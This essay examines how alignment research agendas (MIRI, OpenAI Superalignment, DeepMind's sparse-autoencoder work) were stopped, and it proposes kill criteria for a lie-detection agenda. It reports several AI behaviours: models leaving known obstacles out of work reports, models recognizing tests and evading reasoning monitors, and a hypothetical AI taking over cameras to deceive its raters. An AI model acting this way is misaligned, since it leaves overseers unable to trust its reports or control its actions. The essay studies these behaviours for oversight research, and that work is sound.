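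ARIA's program page still listed Ammann as programme director in October 2026, but listed nobody in that role by late November. The next director will inherit eight projects that someone else chose, with a year of funding left, and the published plans don't specify what result should end any of them.

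## Three alignment agendas that were stopped or scaled back

ARIA was an outside funder, so it could cancel its £18 million award before anyone had started the research. In most alignment agendas, the researchers or their employer decide whether to continue, with no funder reviewing the work at the end of each phase. Three well-known agendas ended or shrank this way between 2020 and 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave up on a search for new foundations for AI, OpenAI dissolved a team with a four-year plan, and researchers at Google DeepMind lost confidence in a method for reading what goes on inside a language model. Only the DeepMind researchers based their decision even partly on a test.

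### MIRI's search for new foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the oldest organizations working on alignment. Its main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people.

Developers train today's leading AI systems by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers in a network to reduce its errors. This works very well, but nobody designs the resulting reasoning, and people find it hard to follow. In 2017 MIRI's leaders began looking for another way to build AI, one that developers could understand from the start. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes the original aims, which included finding "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization".

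MIRI had a strategic reason for this. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, quotes a 2017 summary of it in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). MIRI thought developers would need to know what every part of an AGI system was doing and why. It also expected that most kinds of AGI, once built, would take years of extra work to make safe. MIRI therefore had to find a better approach before anyone else built AGI, and nobody knew when that would happen.

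The research had no numerical milestones. MIRI had a hiring target of about ten new research staff in two years, which it nearly met, but the closest thing to a review of the research was a yearly public letter. In December 2019 MIRI wrote that it was making "steady progress" but that the concrete results were disappointing. A year later Nate Soares, the executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's cofounder, still had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

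Soares reached this judgment partly by comparing the speed of the research with the time he thought was left. If a theory needs another 30 years of work and AGI is 15 years away, it will be no use even if it is correct. Bensinger explained in 2022 that the leaders thought MIRI's research was producing results, but too slowly to matter. This argument needs neither milestones nor a demonstration that the theory is wrong. Soares didn't know whether the fault lay with the theory, the difficulty of the subject or MIRI's execution. Some DARPA programs have rival teams whose results help answer this question, but MIRI had no rival teams.

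Outsiders can't check the judgment because MIRI kept most of this research private and gave no date for AGI in its 2020 update. MIRI published other work that year, including Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

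There are still reasons to take the judgment seriously. Soares and Yudkowsky were criticizing their own favorite project, and they had not run out of money. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had given MIRI $4.38 million that year, and MIRI skipped its usual winter fundraiser because it wanted firmer plans to show donors first. But the leaders were also pessimistic about most other people's alignment proposals, so their loss of hope may reflect their general outlook as much as the results.

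A written rule would have made the decision easier to check. In 2017 MIRI could have recorded which results it expected by the end of 2019 and roughly when it expected AGI. Its disappointment that December would then have counted as missing a target, and it might have changed course a year sooner. But two years may be too short to judge a new theory, so a strict rule could also have stopped the work too early.

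Bensinger said the decision was made by a critical mass of MIRI's research leaders, who gave a lot of weight to Soares's and Yudkowsky's views. Some of the researchers left, some tried to rescue the project and others explored new ideas. MIRI considered adopting a different approach or hosting several. By 2022 neither Soares nor Yudkowsky was focusing on alignment research, because they knew of no direction that seemed promising enough. Other MIRI researchers continued its older theoretical research.

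MIRI later turned to policy and public outreach. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed this but wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge could do such different work. MIRI's leaders had no better research project to move to, so they gained less from stopping than a DARPA manager usually does.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave a new team a four-year deadline to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

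Companies train AI systems partly by having people judge their answers, which will stop working if people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The plan had three steps:

1. Train the AI researcher, using other AI systems to help people evaluate work that is too hard for them to judge alone.
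2. Check it by automatically searching for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Test the checks by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the checks catch the worst kinds.

The third step could have served as a midterm exam, since a team can count how many of its deliberately bad models it detects, but OpenAI did not set a required detection rate or a date. It described the final exam only in a footnote, which defined solving the problem as including convincing the machine learning and safety community that it was solved. That standard is reasonable, but a community has no agreed way to announce that it is convinced, so OpenAI could have named a panel of reviewers. OpenAI also wrote in the footnote that if the team did not become very confident in its solutions, its findings should at least help others plan.

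In May 2024, ten months into the four years, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. About half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work all told Fortune (2024) that it had never received anything close to the promised computing power. Instead, it drew on an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

One source told Fortune that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be 2.5 percent of the total three years later.

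In late 2023 the team published experiments in which a small model supervised the training of a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The larger model usually performed better than its supervisor but worse than it would have if trained on correct answers. This early result was encouraging for one part of the plan, but it was much too little to show whether an AI system could do alignment research and whether people could trust it.

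OpenAI therefore ended the team without testing its agenda. The team had used about a fifth of its time and, by Fortune's account, much less than its share of the computing power. Its end is not good evidence that the idea was bad, and it can't reasonably be counted as a false stop either. DARPA's robot truck program also lost its main supporter shortly before it ended, but only after three years of driving tests. Work on OpenAI's agenda continued in a similar form after the team ended, because Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, and pursued similar research there.

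A kill criterion based on research results would have made no difference, because results didn't decide what happened to the team. A written rule about resources might have helped. OpenAI could have stated how much computing power the team would get each quarter and named an executive to explain any shortfall publicly. The company could still have broken this promise, but outsiders would have known within months instead of learning about it from anonymous sources after the team's leaders had left.

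### How sparse autoencoders work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries to work out what is happening inside AI models. It is the only one of the three groups that published a detailed experiment along with its decision.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Some of these numbers are the outputs of neurons, the network's basic units. The obvious way to understand a network, working out what each neuron does, seemed not to work because many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things (Anthropic, 2023). In one image-recognition model, for example, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

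A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that people train to untangle this mixture. It has a large dictionary of "latents", each with its own direction in the space of activations. It rebuilds each list of activations, *x*, by adding up a few of these directions:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant, *d*₁ is the direction of the first latent and *f*₁ is how strongly that latent is active. One DeepMind experiment used a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding *x* accurately and penalizes it for using many latents at once, so most of the *f* values are zero for any piece of text. Researchers hoped that each latent would stand for one recognizable concept, and that together the latents would give a complete list of the model's concepts.

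It is hard to tell how well an SAE works because nobody has a correct list of the model's concepts to compare its latents with. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind decided to judge SAEs by their usefulness. They wrote in March 2025 that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. They looked for an objectively measurable task that other people cared about and that SAEs seemed likely to do well.

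### The harmful-intent test

The team chose the task of detecting harmful user requests. It used the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an openly available Google model, and trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks of wording that get a model to ignore its safety training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The important test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

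The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labeled examples and adds up the results to get a score. The SAE version did the same with only one to 50 latents. The researchers expected the ordinary probe to do better on familiar prompts. But they thought a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to learn accidental patterns, and so would do better on new kinds of prompts.

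The linear probe instead generalized better than the probes that used SAE latents. The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and other prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on the new kinds. The best single latent didn't fit even the training prompts well. A probe using about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

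The researchers also ran a linear probe on the activations that the SAE reconstructed from all its latents. The table shows how much worse this probe did than the one on the original activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | Other familiar prompts | New kinds of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 lower | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| With extra training on chat | 0.001 lower | 0.002 lower | 0.039 lower |

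These differences seem to be in AUROC. If so, the probe on the original SAE's version would rank about one in 20 pairs of new prompts in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. The SAE had lost information that the detector needed.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. Among the latents that best separated the two groups of prompts, the researchers found one that seemed to respond to question marks. They noticed that only the harmless training prompts included questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, and the corrections probably helped the linear probe too. The test was therefore slightly unfair to SAEs, though the team thought it could have found these problems by other means.

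### Why DeepMind's team changed course

The team gave research on improving SAEs lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool, and it moved to other work, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive. Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing results alone would not have been enough to change direction. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, listed his other reasons in an online exchange that Marks reposted: several other attempts to use SAEs had failed, researchers kept finding flaws in the method, and its few successes seemed narrow or contrived. Members of the team disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent test.

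Some of the supporting evidence came from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who tested SAE probes on a much wider range of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they repeatedly got promising results that disappeared once they tried hard to find a good simple method to compare with. This counts strongly against SAEs, because the researchers had wanted them to beat the simpler methods. But Nanda and Rajamanoharan were two of the paper's five authors, so it isn't fully independent of DeepMind's own experiment.

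This decision came closer to using a kill criterion than the other two. The team had a measurable task, a baseline and a prediction that turned out to be wrong. It had also decided that it would be a good sign if SAEs beat the baseline, or came close while working differently. However, its post gives no numerical threshold and no prior commitment about what the team would do if SAEs failed. The researchers chose the task, ran the test and interpreted the result themselves, but a bias against SAEs is unlikely because they had already put a lot of work into the method.

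### What defenders of SAEs replied

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on new kinds of prompts when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not mainly a claim about SAEs. He thought even a perfect SAE might not improve results on such prompts. A fairer test, he suggested, would let a person look at the latents and decide which ones the detector should ignore. He also argued that when a simple classifier does a task better, this should usually lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, not just of SAEs.

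This is a good objection to the test with a few latents, and Smith and colleagues partly accept it. They wrote that they had become less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe, partly because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The objection is weaker against the test with rebuilt activations, which used every latent and still lost useful information. Nanda would have been happy if SAEs had come close, but the large gap suggested to him that they had missed the right concepts. Marks conceded that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed.

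Peng, Movva and colleagues offered another defense in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025). They argue that the negative results come from tasks where people already know which concept they want, such as harmful intent, and that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. DeepMind's question-mark discovery fits this argument well. But Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns of the same kind with simpler methods, so SAEs also need to beat good baselines at discovery.

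Both defenses are mostly compatible with what DeepMind did. The team never said SAEs were useless, and it named exploring mysterious behavior as a promising use. The defenders' strongest complaint is about the choice of test. If the team had published its plan before the experiment, Marks could have objected then, and the team might have added the test he preferred.

### Later evidence about neurons

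In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, questioned the reason for building SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped produce. For example, the famous neuron that responded to cats and cars turned out to detect a V shape common to both.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, and that another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7 percent of neurons, even by its most generous measure. He credits the difference to better tools and newer models. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 percent figure depends on how much weak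 activity a researcher includes and on what counts as one job.

Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, also unpersuaded, wrote that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, because someone can know what each part of a machine responds to without knowing how the parts work together.

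Other researchers have found some support for the neuron view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons can describe a model's computations about as sparsely as SAE latents can. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

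Larger models may still be hard to read this way. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token (a word or part of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many per token.

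If the neuron view is right, SAEs were mostly a solution to a problem that didn't exist, and DeepMind was right to spend less on them. But this wasn't among the team's reasons in March 2025, so it would have been partly lucky. In December 2025 the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. The same evidence counts against that move, because those attempts look more promising if neurons are readable.

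Neither Cammarata's estimate nor the 1 percent figure shows that neurons are better than a linear probe at a practical task. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the second part of the Anthropic study, comes closer to DeepMind's test. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons to detect harmful text without using labeled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labels. This is consistent with DeepMind's finding that a simple trained classifier is hard to beat when labels are available. It also gives some support to Marks and Peng, because the neurons were useful without labels and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in other models.

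Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that over the past year the team had shifted from trying to understand models completely to work likely to help safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people need other ways to monitor them. This only weakly supports DeepMind's decision, because Lindsey's reasons are mainly about what safety work now needs, and a team can postpone a long-term project for that reason even if it is going well.

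DeepMind's researchers wrote that they could return to SAEs if they found an especially important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the method's main flaws. The neuron results don't clearly meet either condition, since they offer a replacement for SAEs rather than an improvement to them.

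## Writing kill criteria for an alignment agenda

DeepMind's researchers tested sparse autoencoders without first agreeing on a score that would make them stop. A usable kill criterion consists of an observation, a threshold, a date, a decider and a consequence. The table gives a vague and a usable version of each, for an agenda on detecting when AI models lie.

| Part | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
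| Observation | Progress on honesty | Share of known lies that the detector catches, with false alarms on 1% of honest statements |
| Threshold | Promising results | At least 60%, and 15 points more than a simple baseline |
| Date | After the first phase | June 30, 2028 |
| Decider | The research community | The funder's research director, by name |
| Consequence | We will reassess | Funding for the agenda ends three months later |

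DARPA's GALE translation program had every part except the consequence.

The choice of decider matters most when a result is close to the threshold. One example is Anthropic's 2026 measure of how much AI was speeding up its own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that the speedup was large "but not yet by a factor of 2", while a private version of the same report added that it could plausibly be more than 2. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

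Anthropic set the threshold, measured itself against it and announced the result. Nobody can measure a research speedup precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so this doesn't mean Anthropic acted in bad faith. But someone with no stake in the answer should decide a case that close, and the rule should state in advance how to treat a near miss.

### An invented agenda for catching lies

The goal of the following invented agenda is to use a language model's internal activity to detect its deliberate falsehoods. A 2022 list of research areas co-written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes honest AI as models that output only what they hold to be true. A model that is sincerely wrong is still honest by this definition, so the detector should ignore its mistakes.

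The team's answers to the Heilmeier questions might be:

1. We want to build a detector that gives a warning when an AI model tells someone something it has good reason to think is false.
2. Today, people or other AI models read what the model writes. They miss lies that sound plausible.
3. We will use the model's activations instead. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* argues that these correspond to the model's reasoning and are hard for it to control.
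4. Companies that leave AI agents to work alone need to know whether a report of finished work is true.
5. The detector may learn what invented lies look like and then miss real ones.
6. It will cost $6 million, including $300,000 for independent testing.
7. It will take three years, from January 2027 to December 2029.
8. The midterm exam is in June 2028 and the final exam is in late 2029, both on models we have never seen.

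For the midterm exam, the team hands over its code at the end of March 2028. An outside tester then picks four language models released after that date. One model's activations can't be compared directly with another's, so the tester uses the team's code to train a new detector for each model. The training examples are simple lies that the model is instructed to tell, but the exam uses lies that the model tells without instruction.

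That change is the hardest part of the exam. Anthropic warns that a detector trained on artificial examples may fail on models' real behavior. Hendrycks's list similarly criticizes honesty research up to 2022 for mostly goading models into lying in contrived situations.

The tester can get more natural lies by giving models tasks with a hidden obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes such a test, called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI found that its newest models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. In the exam, the tester might ask a model to check figures against a file that isn't there. Suppose the model fails to find the file but reports that the figures match. The tester then shows the same record to a fresh copy of the model and asks whether the file was there. If the copy correctly answers no, the first report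 counts as a lie. If the copy is also confused, the report counts as a mistake and the tester leaves it out.

For each model, the tester collects 400 lies and 2,000 honest reports. The tester adjusts the detector until it gives a false alarm on 20 of the honest reports, then counts the lies the detector catches. The baseline is another language model that reads the same conversations and is also allowed 20 false alarms. It is inexpensive to run and needs no access to activations, so a detector that can't beat it has little use. To pass for a given model, the detector must catch at least 240 of the 400 lies, and at least 60 more than the baseline.

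The limit on false alarms matters because lies are probably rare. Suppose a company's agents write 100,000 reports and 100 of them are lies. A detector that just passed the midterm exam would catch 60 lies but also flag about 1,000 honest reports, so only one warning in 18 would be correct. That is good enough halfway through an agenda but not for a product. The final exam could therefore require the detector to catch 80 percent of lies while flagging only one in 1,000 honest reports, which would make nearly half its warnings correct.

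With 400 lies, chance can easily move the score five percentage points in either direction. The rule should allow for this. It might read:

> If the detector misses either threshold on two or more of the four models by June 30, 2028, the research director will end the agenda's funding on September 30. If a score is within five points of a threshold, the tester will collect 400 more lies and use the combined result. The director may overrule the result once, for an error in the test, and must publish the reasons. The funder will pay the team's salaries for six months after funding ends, and the team may apply with a different idea.

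The last sentence protects the team members when their project ends, much as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does, so they have less reason to argue with the tester.

### What a pass or a failure tells the funder

A viable agenda, in this example, is one that would pass its final exam if the funder paid for all three years. Suppose the funder thinks that 30 percent of agendas like this are viable. It expects 70 percent of the viable ones to pass the midterm exam, because some good methods will still be immature. It also expects 20 percent of the others to pass, through luck or an easy set of lies. Out of 100 such agendas:

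- 30 are viable, of which 21 pass and 9 fail
- 70 are not viable, of which 14 pass and 56 fail

The chance that an agenda is viable, given its result, is then:

after a pass: 21 ÷ (21 + 14) = 60%

after a failure: 9 ÷ (9 + 56) ≈ 14%

If the funder stops every agenda that fails, it stops 65 agendas, including 9 of the 30 viable ones. The false-stop rate, which is the share of viable agendas stopped, is therefore 30 percent, while the share of stops that are mistakes is 9 of 65, or about 14 percent.

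People who disagree about the agenda can use the same exam, but a single result can't settle the matter for both. A skeptic who starts at 10 percent rises to 28 percent after a pass, about the same as an optimist who starts at 50 percent and drops to 27 percent after a failure.

A 14 percent chance of success may not be low enough to justify stopping. Continuing still has a positive expected value if success would be worth more than about seven times the remaining cost of $3 million. Many alignment researchers hope to help prevent a catastrophe, and doing so would be worth far more than $21 million. By that reasoning, almost no result would justify stopping.

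But the funder has other uses for the money. If it can start a new agenda with a 30 percent chance of being viable and a similar payoff and cost, leaving the money with the failing one halves the funder's chance of success. So the funder should compare a failing agenda with the best application it would otherwise turn down. If it has no good applications, it should be slower to stop, and a fixed rule can't easily account for that.

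A second exam can help, but its effect depends on how the funder uses it. The table assumes that both exams have the same pass rates and that luck in one does not affect the result of the other.

| Rule | Viable agendas stopped, of 30 | Non-viable agendas continued, of 70 | Chance that a continuing agenda is viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exam | 9 | 14 | 60% |
| Two exams, must pass both | 15.3 | 2.8 | 84% |
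| Two exams, must pass at least one | 2.7 | 25.2 | 52% |

Requiring an agenda to pass two exams makes the funder much surer that the agendas it keeps are viable, but it stops just over half of the viable ones. Letting agendas retake a failed exam cuts the false-stop rate from 30 percent to 9 percent, but more bad agendas survive. An agenda that fails twice has only about a 6 percent chance of being viable. One that passes one exam and fails the other has a 36 percent chance, close to what it was before the exams.

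A funder with many strong applicants can require two passes. If only one team is working on an important problem, allowing a second attempt after a failure makes more sense, because nobody else will correct the mistake if the funder wrongly ends the work.

In practice, the two exams will not be independent. If both use missing files to produce lies, and the detector has learned something specific to missing files, it will pass both for the same wrong reason. In the extreme case, the second exam always gives the same result as the first and adds no information. The second exam should therefore use a different kind of lie, such as a model hiding a mistake it made in a calculation.

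The 70 and 20 percent figures are guesses, which weakens the whole calculation. The funder can improve the second guess by running the exam on some deliberately bad detectors, such as one trained on scrambled labels. If many pass, the exam is too easy.

### Nobody agrees how to measure alignment

A broader criticism is that these calculations assume that a valid test exists. Anthropic writes that its measurements of alignment cover "relatively surface-level properties". Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. AI companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

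METR's review of Anthropic's evidence supports this criticism. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not remove anything.

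A method that can't detect a higher risk is useless as an exam, even if its results are reassuring. Suppose a test comes out clean 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 90 percent of the time when it is high. Someone who puts the chance of high risk at 20 percent would still put it at 19 percent after a clean result. If an alignment agenda's goal were a clean result on this test, it would nearly always succeed, whether or not it had made anything safer.

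A kill criterion has to measure whether an agenda can do what its researchers say it can, which doesn't require measuring alignment. In the invented example, the tester knows which reports are lies and only has to count how many the detector catches. Researchers can test other agendas the same way by planting a problem themselves, as OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to do with deliberately misaligned models. A method that misses planted problems is unlikely to find ones that researchers don't already know about.

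This answers only part of the criticism. An agenda can pass a narrow test and still contribute little to safety, much as Harpy met its speech targets without being practical. Failing the test is stronger evidence for stopping than passing it is for continuing. The criterion also doesn't help an agenda that aims to understand models rather than to detect or prevent something, unless its researchers first name a task that better understanding should make possible, as DeepMind's team did. They might reasonably object that any single task is a poor substitute for what they want to know.

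### Later models may behave differently

An exam on the models of 2028 is useful only if it predicts something about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for his colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that capabilities and behavior could change suddenly with scale. Exams also go out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

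A funder can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose half of the agendas that are viable on today's models will still work on the models that matter, and 10 percent of those that don't work today will work later, perhaps because larger models separate truth from falsehood more clearly. The chance that the agenda will work when it matters is then 22 percent before the exam, 34 percent after a pass and 16 percent after a failure.

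The exam is now much less informative, because the chance after a pass is only about twice the chance after a failure, down from more than four times. Its result can still help a funder choose between two agendas, but is a weak reason on its own to end one.

Testing on unseen models reduces the problem a little, because it rules out methods that work only on the models the team studied. The tester could also include small and large models from the same family and plot the results. A detector that catches 80 percent of lies in the smallest model and 60 percent in the largest has passed on both, but it gets worse as the models get larger. A funder should probably care more about this trend than about the average.

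### Models that recognize the exam

Some models can tell when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Its alignment scores were similar to GPT-6 Astra's. Mowshowitz sees the similar scores as a sign of lost ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

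Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had already run into this problem with GPT-6 Astra. The news site Transformer reports that Apollo found so many signs of the model recognizing tests that low rates of misbehavior did "not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a few days after release to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

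When models can recognize tests, a criterion that counts bad behavior is almost useless. An agenda that aims to make models lie less could pass because its model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. This is less of a problem for an agenda that builds a lie detector, because testing the detector requires models to lie. If a model recognizes the test and tells the truth, the tester gets too few lies and can notice the problem.

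The rule should state what happens if a model tells too few lies for the exam to count. For example, if a model produces fewer than 400 lies in 20,000 tasks, the tester could replace it with another model. If three replacements also fall short, the exam would be void, which is neither a pass nor a failure, and the funder would pay for six more months and a new exam. Without this clause, the team and the funder would have to argue about how to treat the shortfall after seeing it.

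A harder case is a model that realizes it is being tested and lies anyway, as if playing a part. The detector might then learn to recognize acting instead of lying. The tester can check for this by including real reports from companies' records, where someone later discovered that the model had lied. There may be only a few dozen of these, too few to set a precise threshold, but a detector should fail if it catches most of the staged lies and almost none of the real ones.

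### Theory without a schedule

Theoretical research seems the least suited to an exam with a fixed date, because nobody can promise a proof by a deadline and a theory may look hopeless until shortly before it works. MIRI's leaders gave up their search for new foundations without any test, and it is hard to name one that would have been fair.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, set out a research method in 2021 that comes closer to a test than most. In *My research methodology*, he alternates between proposing a way to train AI that might keep it aligned and looking for a plausible story in which that training leads to "egregious misalignment". If he finds one, he drops or changes the proposal. He doesn't need to show that the story is likely.

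One of his examples is an AI system that watches the world through cameras. It predicts what the cameras would record after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans that people would rate highly. In the failure story, the system comes to understand the world better than its raters do, and can then find a plan that takes control of the cameras and shows people a pleasant fiction. The predicted videos look excellent, so people approve the plan. People can see this serious flaw in the proposal without building the system.

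This works as a kill criterion for a proposal. The observation is a failure story, the threshold is plausibility, and the consequence is that the researcher moves on. It is also very quick to apply, because Christiano can use simple or extreme imaginary cases without knowing what future AI will look like. The method will reject some proposals that would have worked in practice, since a plausible failure may never happen, but a mistaken rejection usually wastes only the thinking already done.

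But the method has no deadline, and Christiano decides for himself which failure stories are plausible. It also doesn't apply to the agenda as a whole, because a researcher can keep thinking of new proposals for decades. Christiano guessed there was a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could think of a plausible failure story. He expected a failed search would probably still identify simple "hard cases" in which misalignment seems inevitable.

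A funder could turn that guess into a rule. For example, it might pay two critics from outside the team to attack each proposal for eight weeks. If no proposal had survived after two years, and the team had found no hard case that the critics considered new and important, the funder would not renew the grant. A third researcher would settle disputes about whether a critic's story is plausible, since critics paid to find flaws have a reason to defend far-fetched ones.

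This would make it possible to stop a theoretical agenda for a stated reason, but two years is still an arbitrary period. Someone who thinks the theory needs ten years will expect the rule to cause a false stop, and no calculation can prove them wrong. The rule is more useful for a team that, like MIRI, thinks it has little time before advanced AI arrives, because such a team already has a deadline, even if it hasn't written it down.

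### When several funders pay

DARPA can usually end its programs on its own. An alignment agenda may get money from two charities, a government and an AI company, so if one funder stops paying because its kill criterion is met, the researchers might just turn to the others, much as Jan Leike took his research from OpenAI to Anthropic.

This protects viable agendas from mistakes. Suppose five funders each run their own exam with the same pass rates as before, and any one can keep the agenda going. The chance that all five stop a viable agenda is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent, but the chance that at least one continues a non-viable agenda is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

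The funders' mistakes will not be fully independent, so the real figures would be less extreme. They would also improve if the funders shared their evidence. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators' work. If funders did the same, a second funder reading the exam results might see that the detector failed only on very short reports and pay for a narrower version, or see that it failed on everything and save its money.

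Each funder's rule should therefore cover only its own money. The rule can't end the agenda, but a public failure makes the next grant harder to win.

### What applicants have to write now

Existing questionnaires for alignment research partly overlap with the Heilmeier questions. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika included one, with five completed examples, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). Researchers who fill it out explain how their work is meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, identify the hazards or failures it directly affects, and describe a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life.

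These are demanding versions of "What are you trying to do?" and "Who cares?". They could expose a project connected to safety only by a sentence in its introduction. But the questionnaire is for analyzing a contribution, not for deciding when to stop. According to its instructions, no single answer decisively shows whether work is relevant to reducing the risk, and a researcher could answer every question well without naming a result that would change their mind.

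Hendrycks's list of research areas comes closer to an exam. For each area, it describes what advanced research could look like, rates the area's importance, neglectedness and tractability, and sets out criticisms. For honesty, advanced research could produce a technique that reliably detects when a model's internal representations conflict with its output. Adding a number, a date and a set of models would turn that description into a final exam like the one above. The neglectedness rating also helps in deciding whether to stop, because wrongly stopping an agenda does more harm in an area where few other people are working.

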